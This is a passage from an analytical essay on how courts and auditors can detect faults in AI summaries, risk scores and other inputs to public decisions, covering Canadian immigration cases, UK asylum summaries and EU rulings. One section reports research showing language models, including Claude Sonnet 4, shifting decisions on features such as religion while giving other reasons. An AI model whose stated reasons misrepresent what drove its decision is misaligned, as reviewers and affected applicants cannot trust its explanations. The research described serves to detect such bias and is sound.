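Under the court's approach, a faulty input can stay in use even after an applicant wins. Khosravi and Mehrara each got a new decision from a different officer, but since neither judge established whether Chinook had contributed to the mistake, the orders did not stop the next officer from using the same spreadsheet. In the benefit case, a court might overturn the refusal because the reasons ignored the rheumatologist's letter. The agency could then give a new official the same two-page summary, and other claimants'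 summaries might have the same fault.

Justice Battista saw part of the danger and quoted an appeal judge's warning that an authority which improperly withholds what it relied on may put its decisions beyond review. He thought that if an order to produce documents proves useless, the court should consider the missing information when it decides whether the authority has justified its decision. At the end of the judgment, he added that IRCC's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. He wrote that the requirement to justify public power would be "hollow" without a basic understanding of how officials exercise it.

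This gives IRCC a reason to keep its records but does not order it to do so. A future judge could hold the deletion against the department, but only if an applicant first persuaded the judge that the deleted material mattered.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use these tools, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. Such requests have been useful. Prehar reproduces a chart, obtained by a lawyer this way, of how IRCC sorts applications by complexity. But a request can uncover only documents that still exist, so it may show how a tool generally works without showing what one officer saw on a deleted screen.

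### "Clear evidence"

Later applicants have met the same obstacle. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes two cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman whose relatives had received nearly identical refusals argued that the officer had relied on Chinook instead of considering each application, and that the decision had come too quickly. The court found that the refusals were similar because the family had submitted the same documents, and said that different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the court said that using it raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness "in itself and without clear evidence".

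Both rulings seem right on their facts. Similar reasons are weak evidence of automation when the applications are also similar. But "clear evidence" is a demanding standard when the tool's output disappears every day. Mondaq suggests that applicants may need to call computing experts, and Tao's experience suggests that even an expert with more than a thousand pages may not be enough.

The Federal Court has kept to this approach in 2026. Yazdani (2026), who had represented both Haghshenas and Raja, reports in *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that in *Kamyab* the court upheld the refusal of another entrepreneur's work permit and rejected a claim of "mass refusal". Such a claim alleges a pattern, which one applicant's file can't establish. In July, Karas (2026) reported in *AI and accountability* that broad attacks on automation had generally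 failed, while challenges to specific defects in an officer's reasoning had done better.

These cases may not be a fair sample of the problem. According to Prehar, IRCC settled many early challenges to Chinook, so no judge ruled on them. Higher courts have not resolved the matter. An immigration case normally goes to appeal only if the judge certifies a question of general importance, and the judges in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* certified none.

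Bellissimo (2026), in *Drawing the Line*, calls for legislation to set standards for decision-support systems, whether or not they count as AI, and for independent audits that the public can read. An audit could start with the software, even if no applicant had found a mistake in a refusal letter.

### When people can't check a score

American courts have faced a related problem with scores from private companies. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year Wisconsin prison sentence because the trial judge had mentioned his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a program that estimates the likelihood of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis could not check how it had turned his answers and criminal record into a rating.

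The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the rating and could check the information that went into it, and the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required written warnings about the program's limits and told judges to explain the other factors that independently support a sentence.

Loomis had more to examine than Mehrara, who never saw the spreadsheet. But the court's main safeguard was another set of stated reasons. Like the judges in the war crimes experiment, a judge influenced by a risk rating could find independent support for the sentence, here in the defendant's criminal record, and might sincerely believe the rating had made no difference.

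Teachers in Houston got further in their court challenge. Their school district rated them partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with a statistical prediction, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret even from the district. Correcting one teacher's score would have required rerunning the whole district's analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

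In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that they had no meaningful way to check their scores, which denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The judge did not make them prove first that a particular score was wrong, because their complaint was that they could not check the calculation. They therefore avoided the circular problem that Canadian applicants face. The judge rejected a separate argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for decisions. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

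Part of the difference comes from what was at stake. The Constitution protects a teacher's established job, whereas Canadian courts stress that foreigners have no unqualified right to enter the country and are owed only a low level of procedural fairness. A disability claimant might fall between the two groups, or closer to the teachers if the agency was ending a benefit the claimant already received.

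### Would US courts call a hidden input arbitrary?

The main legal challenge to a US federal agency's use of AI would probably come under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. An agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely overlook an important aspect of a problem. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem, a legal research intern, argues that an agency using AI can't know whether it has obeyed either rule. For example, a model bought from a company may have learned from social media posts and picked up racial bias that no official would put in writing.

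Judges can't see into officials' minds either, so they check that agencies follow proper procedures. Salem thinks they should hesitate to extend this compromise to AI, because agencies can't avoid human imperfection but can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath and have whistleblower protections that encourage candour.

An agency can run counterfactual tests, as Rickman did with care records, so Salem goes too far in claiming that an agency has no way of knowing what a model took into account. A court might reasonably ask to see the test results instead of treating every use of AI as suspect.

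The rule against overlooking an important aspect of a problem looks more promising for catching omissions. Salem gives the example of an Arkansas computer program that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". That answer was accurate in a sense, but the program didn't account for the amputation. A lawyer could make a similar argument about a summary that left out the rheumatologist's letter, as long as the agency had kept the summary.

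### When preparing the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has changed where the law draws the line between an input and a decision. EU data protection law gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, and entitles them to information about how such decisions work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A person who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted the information, citing trade secrets. It argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

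That argument closely resembles IRCC's point that an officer always decides. In its 2023 ruling, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The lender makes the formal decision but generally can't explain the score, and the credit agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to because it had not formally decided anything.

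The ruling depends on how the score is used in practice. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The reasoning would be much weaker if officials only glanced at a risk rating and often departed from it. The ruling is harder still to apply to summaries, because a summary doesn't produce a probability about a person. A lawyer could argue that an official who reads only the summary draws strongly on it, but a court would have to extend the ruling to agree.

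In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. That would in effect give her the findings of a counterfactual test.

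The judges also ruled that a company that wants to keep information confidential as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Under that rule, an applicant in Mehrara's position would not need to prove what a secret document contained before a judge could look at it. But this works only if the document still exists, and IRCC would have deleted the spreadsheet by the end of the day.

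## What have checks on the UK's AI asylum summaries found?

IRCC deleted the screen that Fatemah Mehrara's officer saw, so nobody can compare it with her application. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has had specialists check some of the AI summaries it gives to officials who decide asylum claims.

A person who claims asylum in the UK explains in an interview why they fear returning home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript for that official. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, found in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The Home Office piloted the tool in 2024 and gave it to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

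### The pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week rounds in two offices, which the department picked because they were available. In the first round, 60 decision makers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Across both rounds, the test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95. The test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

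Technical specialists read every summary before a decision maker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Assessors later reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion of each. None of their reasons for not upholding a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

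That conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened. Suppose the software writes 1,000 summaries, 90 of them are bad, and one bad summary in three leads to a wrong decision. Caseworkers who receive all 1,000 will make 30 wrong decisions because of them. If specialists remove the 90 first, as they did in the pilot, those 30 mistakes won't happen and assessors can't find them. The pilot could therefore show that screened summaries did no obvious damage, but not what would happen if caseworkers also received the bad ones.

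The test of decision quality was also small. The comparison group had only 95 cases, and the assessors reviewed a sample of them, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

The evaluators interviewed 11 of the officials, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, since almost all the shoppers in the stockings experiment denied being influenced by position. Of the 26 people who responded to a survey after the first round, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, even though specialists had already removed the ones they considered bad.

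The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript to check any sentence they doubted.

### Since the rollout

In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about error rates. The minister then responsible for asylum gave the 9% figure from the 2024 pilot in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). The tool went live a week later.

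Specialists have since checked 203 summaries from the live system. Illingworth, citing a freedom of information disclosure, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, with 95% confidence. If they picked summaries that looked doubtful, the true rate could be much lower.

The passes and failures add up to 184, and the published figures give no result for the other 19. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If all 45 first-stage failures were among those 56, another 11 must have got there because someone flagged them, and some of the missing 19 may be among these. The overall failure rate depends on how one counts:

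| Method of counting | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at the first review, out of all 203 | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| Leaving out the 19 without a result | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| Treating all 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Only failures at the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) quotes the campaigners citing both the 22% and 15% figures, and notes that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. If a pass at the second review cancels an earlier failure, 15% is the better figure. That is still higher than the pilot's 9%, but different marking rules could explain a gap of that size.

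The Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries between April and July. This figure is based on 203 checks and an estimated 70,000 cases, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000, so the small percentage doesn't make the results unreliable. The bigger problem is that specialists no longer screen all the summaries. In the pilot, there was a good chance that a specialist would remove a claimant's bad summary, but now almost no claimants have that protection.

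Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. But specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries. Caseworkers may have noticed many faults and corrected for them without telling anyone, or they may have missed them. The number of reports doesn't show which happened, so a low number isn't evidence that the summaries are good.

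### An important omission can pass

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. In September 2026, the Home Office explained that a summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that a poor relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail.

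Suppose a man says on page 12 of his interview transcript that police detained him for handing out political leaflets, and on page 38 that officers came to his parents' house looking for him after he fled. The summary includes the leaflets and the detention but not the visit. Everything in it is true, and it gives a caseworker a reasonable first idea of the claim, so it could pass with a low score for relevance. But the visit may be the best evidence that the police would still be interested in him if he went back.

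The rule lets the specialist decide whether this summary is useful without the visit, and fail it if not. Without the relevance scores, outsiders can't tell how many of the 139 passes omitted something important. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information, so the rollout may have relaxed the standard for omissions. If it did, the gap between the two failure rates understates how much worse the live summaries are.

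There is a reasonable case for the rule if the summary only helps caseworkers navigate a transcript they will then read in full. A caseworker who reaches page 38 will learn about the visit even if the summary left it out.

### Do caseworkers read the whole transcript?

In a second written answer, from 28 April 2026, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office requires decision makers to read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that they cannot use the tool to decide it.

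In March 2026, before the rollout, the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned. The lawyers argue that it is hard to see how a summary would make officials more efficient if they had to consider the whole transcript carefully. They suspect that officials rely on the summaries to a material extent.

However, the time saved doesn't prove that officials skipped pages. People can read a long document faster if they already know the outline, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Forty-nine minutes is also long enough to read 50 pages at about a page a minute. But the evaluation can't show that officials read everything either, because it relied on participants' accounts of their own work. The lawyers recommend software that makes officials open the source material and records that they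 did.

Caseworkers were under pressure before they got the tool. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), covers June to December 2025. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, inspectors found that decision quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level", partly because of a strong focus on productivity. The decline came before the summaries were rolled out, so they can't have caused it, but a caseworker with a backlog has an obvious reason to read only the summary.

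The overall figures don't show the promised efficiency. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the campaigners calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Many other changes could have slowed the system, so these figures don't show that the tool did.

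### What the routine check covers

The Home Office regularly checks the quality of asylum interviews and decisions. According to Norris, this includes checking whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted to support the claim. The AI summary isn't one of those documents. Illingworth reports that the monthly check excludes the summary and that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this in August.

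An assessor doing this check might notice that the decision left out the police visit to the man's parents. But the assessor would have no reason to find out whether the software had omitted it from the summary or the caseworker had overlooked it, so any fault in the summary would go unrecorded.

A decision with a serious gap in its reasoning may still count as correct. Assessors score decisions from QS1 to QS5, and Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats* explains that only QS5 means "incorrect". A decision with a "significant error", which can include a serious omission, scores QS3 and goes back to the caseworker for correction. This scoring makes sense for estimating how many people get the wrong outcome, but a headline accuracy figure based on it would leave out many of the mistakes that a poor summary might cause.

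The legal opinion criticises the pilot's measure of decision quality for a different reason. The lawyers seem to have understood it as a comparison of how often the two groups reached the same outcome. The Home Office describes it as the share of decisions that assessors upheld, which is more useful. But the lawyers' main objection was that the evaluation should have measured whether the summaries identified the facts that mattered, and that still applies.

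### What claimants are told

Claimants can obtain the transcript and audio recording of their interview, and can correct the transcript. But the Home Office doesn't tell them specifically that it has used AI on their claim, and they can't see the summary. If he could see the summary, the man in the example would probably spot the missing visit at once, because he knows what he told the interviewer better than any specialist marking hundreds of summaries could.

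The Open Rights Group's lawyers conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to receive the output. They think withholding this information is probably unlawful, and that an inaccurate summary of someone's personal data would also breach data protection law. They say a caseworker who relied on a summary that omitted a relevant fact could have decided unlawfully, as the Australian minister did in the uranium case.

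This argument was written for a campaign group and is not a court ruling. The Home Office could reply that claimants already have the transcript, which is the document that matters, and that inviting comments on every summary would delay decisions for people who have often waited a long time. That reply depends on caseworkers actually reading the transcript.

The lawyers also suggest an index as an alternative to summaries. It could, for example, list the paragraphs that describe torture. Software could leave a paragraph out of an index too, but the caseworker would at least be reading the claimant's own words.

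Outsiders have struggled to find out how the tool works. The Home Office refused to disclose the prompts, according to the Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*. Their wording could matter, as it did for the summaries of Swiss judgments written for defence lawyers and prosecutors. In *Asylum*, another ministerial answer, Tapp (2026) left open whether the department would publish its data protection assessment. The campaigners have since obtained a redacted version. They want the Home Office to suspend the tool, commission an independent audit and ask the borders inspectorate to examine it. No independent body has inspected the tool, although the inspectorate examined quality assurance in asylum casework generally in 2025.

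### The policy search tool

In July 2025, the Home Office also gave all caseworkers the Asylum Policy Search tool. It answers questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. In a separate pilot, with 270 test cases and 214 comparison cases, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Assessors again upheld similar proportions of decisions in both groups.

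Users in the pilot reported that this tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, although the lawyers had assumed that it also lacked references to its sources. The country notes are public, so a claimant's lawyer can check what the Home Office says about them, which isn't possible with a hidden interview summary. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing the tool's accuracy, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

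### What could an appeal judge learn from the refusal letter?

A refused claimant can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge can consider the claim afresh. A bill proposed in 2026 may change this. In comments on the bill reproduced by the Electronic Immigration Network, the UN refugee agency raises the possibility that the people hearing appeals will not be legally qualified.

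A judge can catch an invented source if the decision names it, as with the nonexistent quotation in *Horvath*. The news report *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) describes how the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child on the basis of a supposed official note that they could return safely. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. It is possible that neither AI tool was involved.

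The man whose summary left out the police visit would have no such clue to offer. Suppose the caseworker accepts in the refusal letter that police detained him over the leaflets, but writes that nothing suggests they are still interested in him. A caseworker who read all 50 pages of the transcript and overlooked one paragraph could have written the same letter, so a judge who read only the letter could not tell whether the caseworker had used a summary, what it contained, or whether the caseworker had opened the transcript.

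If the judge also had the transcript, they could find the visit on page 38 and allow the appeal, but the Home Office might never learn that its software had left out the visit.

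## What catches the distortions that reading the reasons misses?

The Home Office would learn that its software had left out the police visit only if a careful reader compared the summary with the interview transcript. Other distortions take more work to find. To learn whether a risk flag or a misleading tone changed a decision, someone has to decide the same case again without it. The effects of triage appear only across hundreds of cases.

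### Listing the facts first

A checker who starts with the summary will mostly check what it contains. The checker can find omissions by reading the source record first, listing the facts that could affect the decision, and only then opening the summary. In the benefit case, the list might have 20 entries, including the normal gait and the rheumatologist's statement that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. If the summary contains 17 of the 20, its inclusion rate is 85%.

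The rheumatologist's statement may be one of the three missing facts, so the checker should also grade each fact's importance before seeing the summary, and fail any summary that lacks an essential one. Under the Home Office's marking rules, a summary can pass without an essential fact. Graders need a written standard for importance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two leading models grading details from medical consultations agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with a written standard reached 0.66, although the two tests used different models and details.

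Cho and colleagues also labelled whom each fact favoured, which shows when a summary keeps most of the facts but drops those that favour one side. They worked from court judgments, where the court had already settled the facts. In a benefit file, the family doctor and the rheumatologist may disagree, so the list should record what each wrote without deciding who is right.

Checking in the other direction, from the summary back to the file, finds invented statements. Neither check helps much with framing, because a summary can include every fact on the list but present them in a misleading order.

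The main drawback is that somebody has to read the whole file, which is the work the agency bought the software to avoid. Most agencies could do this only for a sample of cases. Checkers also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a test in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

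The marking standard can affect the results more than the summaries do. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI products had written from medical consultations. The same model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any suspected error it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient one. An agency that reports a failure rate should therefore also publish the marking instruction, and keep it the same from year to year if it wants to know whether the summaries are improving.

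### Source links and the person concerned

Software can link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. These links make invented claims easier to catch, since an official who doubts a sentence can check it in seconds. They help much less with omissions. As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect.

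The same links could help catch omissions if the software also listed the documents that no sentence in the summary cites. The rheumatologist's letter would be on that list, probably among appointment reminders and duplicate test results. Skimming the list would take far less time than reading 80 pages. But the letter would not be on the list if the summary had cited it only for the appointment date.

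An authority can also show the summary to the person concerned before deciding. This takes little effort, and the person may immediately notice errors that a trained checker would miss. Kémy Adé would have recognised the invented job duties if shown the summary before the refusal.

This check depends on what the person knows and wants. A claimant whose doctor sent the letter directly to the agency may not know it exists. People also have little reason to report an omission that helps them, like the third blood-pressure reading missing from the veteran's summary sheet. Some will need a translator, and waiting for replies slows every case. An authority could reduce the delay by sending the summary only to applicants the official intends to refuse, since they have the strongest reason to look for mistakes.

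### How accurate are automated checkers?

AI models can now check the statements in a summary fairly well, but their accuracy varies by model. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested AI checkers on short hotel descriptions, found that some models reported too many errors and others too few. Fox and colleagues cite a newer result, in which a checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI summaries of hospital stays. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful to the source or not. The most accurate model disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate on up to 28.6%.

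If a checker wrongly flags one sound sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it will flag at least one sentence in about 88% of flawless 20-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9²⁰). Officials who see warnings on nearly every summary will soon stop reading the warnings.

Omissions are harder for these checkers to catch. Asking whether anything is missing gives a model nothing specific to look for. The AI judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* did little better than guessing at spotting omissions, and rewording the question or asking it eight times instead of once barely helped.

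The researchers got better results by having the AI list the important facts in the consultation before checking the note, as a careful human checker would. In one version, one model listed the facts without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation, and another looked for each fact in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt covering both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The best of the original judges had flagged 8.3% and 6.5%.

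The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, again assuming that 5% of summaries leave out a material fact. The first row repeats the earlier estimate for a reviewer who knows the fact and finds no mention of it in the reasons.

| Warning sign | Summaries with an omission flagged (of 50) | Other summaries flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in the reasons | 50 | 570 | 8% |
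| Single-prompt AI check | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Separate list, then fact-by-fact check | 12 | 26 | 32% |

An agency could follow up 38 or 77 flags much more easily than 620, and the AI checks don't need someone who already knows what is missing. But the checks would miss most of the omissions. Their rates would also differ outside the test, because the researchers created the omissions by removing facts, and the cut-offs they chose did not carry over to notes from real products. An agency would therefore have to recalibrate the checks on its own files.

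*OmitEHR* uses a smaller model, instead of a language model, to judge what is important. Its developers trained this model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the records doctors would carry into their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and the system flags any that are missing. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. In the review where clinicians confirmed 5.6 of its ten flags per summary, they confirmed only 3.3 from a system that used a language model to judge importance.

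A benefits agency could train a similar tool on the passages officials cited in past decisions, but the tool would learn to skip whatever they habitually left out.

To test whether a summary omits a fact, Karkehabadi and colleagues change that fact in the source and measure the probability a language model then assigns to the unchanged summary. If someone changed the rheumatologist's ten minutes to sixty, a summary that mentioned the ten-minute limit should become less probable, while the probability of one that left out the letter should barely change. Someone still has to choose which fact to change, and the developers call the method promising but unfinished.

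### What an authority has to keep

None of these comparisons is possible if the authority deletes what the official saw, as Canada's immigration department did in Mehrara's case.

| Item to keep | What it lets a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| The source record as it stood when the software ran | Whether the letter was already there or arrived later |
| The summary, flags and ranking as the official saw them | What reached the official |
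| The prompt and settings | Whether an instruction caused the omission |
| The model and its version | Which other cases may have the same fault |

The saved summary matters most because a model may write a different one when someone runs it again, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version of the model by then. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they audited. They collected the notes in June and August 2026 and could identify the software only by date. An authority in that position could not tell which claimants' summaries came from a faulty version. Privacy is a weak reason for deleting a two-page summary if the authority is keeping the 80-page file.

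The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, but the requirement does not apply yet. This category is subject to stricter rules and covers many uses in public benefits, migration and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and does not mention prompts or summaries. An authority might therefore have a log showing when the software produced a summary, but no copy of the summary.

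The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A court might not hear a challenge within six months, but a regulator could reasonably say that an appropriate period lasts until the time for appeals has passed. Organisations must also tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. That would prompt a claimant to ask for the summary, but this duty does not entitle them to see it.

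These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

It is also unclear whether a tool that only summarises will count as high-risk. According to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines suggest that systems performing limited functions, such as summarising documents, may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The law firm Freshfields describes a narrow exception for separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A summary that a busy official reads instead of the file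 contributes a great deal to that purpose. Triage scores are less likely to be exempt, because a system in one of the listed areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, as a lawyer explains in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments for systems that make or support decisions about people. One such assessment covers the AI-generated reports in the Temporary Foreign Worker Program. But a department that regards summaries as "not part of the decision-making process", as the immigration department does, may conclude that the directive does not cover them.

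### Changing one detail at a time

Comparing a summary with its source can reveal that the software moved "steady improvement" to the top, but not whether this affected the decision. A counterfactual test can show whether it did, at least on average. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults in language models are difficult or impossible to see in single answers. Each answer may look coherent, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers the model gives to related inputs.

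Someone first has to decide which detail to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models accepted or rejected each applicant and wrote out their reasoning. The test works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. An AI model reads three from each group and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally they write. It does not see the tested model's answers.
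2. For each feature, another model writes two versions of an application, for example one in formal language and one in informal language. A further check discards features whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The tested model decides the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop that feature, because its influence is not hidden.
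4. The tested model decides both versions of each application. McNemar's test ignores the pairs that get the same decision and looks at those where only one version succeeds. If the feature made no difference, each version should win about half of these.
5. Another AI model checks the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. A feature counts as an unverbalised bias if one version wins significantly more often and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of these pairs.

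Testing dozens of features would produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each feature as the number of features grew. They also started with small batches and dropped unpromising features early, which cut the cost by about a third.

They found 52 unverbalised biases in total, some of which came from testing the same thing in different ways. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not ask for Spanish. For loans, five models favoured women and two favoured formally written applications. In admissions, four favoured minority applicants and three favoured women.

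Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would have passed a review of the stated reasons. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

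The effects were small, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. Nobody reading individual refusals would notice a difference of that size, but over 100,000 decisions the average effect would amount to 3,400 decisions. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, but the intervals appear to treat the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants, which makes them wider than they need to be, whereas McNemar's test takes the pairing into account.

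"Bias" here means only that a feature shifts decisions. An employer might have a good reason to prefer formal writing, and the test can't show whether the preference is justified.

A model can be biased even if the test finds no unverbalised biases. The test found none in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because the model's reasoning mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often that the researchers dropped most of the features from the test. The model still had the underlying biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, the test found 85% of the planted biases.

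The test is reliable only if the paired versions differ in nothing but the feature being tested. The quality check threw out 42% of the proposed features, but some odd pairs still got through, including one with an applicant called Miguel Garcia who had a Hindu affiliation. A model might react to the unusual combination rather than the religion. Similarly, a formal rewrite may make an applicant sound better qualified.

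An agency could use the same method to test how its own software affects an AI decision maker. It could remove a risk flag, or move the "steady improvement" paragraph, and see how many decisions change. Because the agency would know what its software adds, it would have to guess less about which features to test.

A model reading the two-page benefit summary would have no reason to suggest adding a rheumatologist's letter that the summary left out. To catch an omission like this, someone would first have to compare the summary with the file, then put the missing fact back and see whether the decision changed. Lee and colleagues did much the same with caveats missing from summaries of company filings.

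Small effects also take many cases to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of pairs get different decisions, 200 pairs are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 percentage points, and 800 pairs are enough for a gap of 4.4. A model could decide 800 pairs overnight, but officials would take much longer. The agency would also have to give the two versions of each case to different officials, since someone who saw both might remember the first.

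### Deciding the same cases twice

An agency that doesn't know what its summaries get wrong can test their overall effect. One official decides each case from the summary, and another decides it from the full file without seeing the summary or the first decision. The agency should assign officials at random, so that the stricter ones don't all end up with the summaries.

Suppose it does this for 500 benefit claims.

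| | Granted from the full file | Refused from the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Granted from the summary | 300 | 12 |
| Refused from the summary | 30 | 158 |

The officials disagree about 42 claims. If the summaries favoured neither outcome, about 21 of these should fall on each side. Instead, 30 claimants lose only when the official uses the summary, and 12 lose only when the official reads the file. McNemar's test squares the difference and divides by the total number of disagreements:

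(30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only five or six times in 1,000 such tests (p ≈ 0.0055), so the agency has good evidence that working from the summaries leads to more refusals (188 instead of 170).

The results still don't show which claimants lost because of a summary, because two officials reading the same full file would also disagree about some claims. If the summaries never helped anyone, ordinary disagreement would explain the 12 and probably about 12 of the 30, leaving about 18 refusals caused by the summaries. If the summaries also helped some claimants, they changed more decisions than that.

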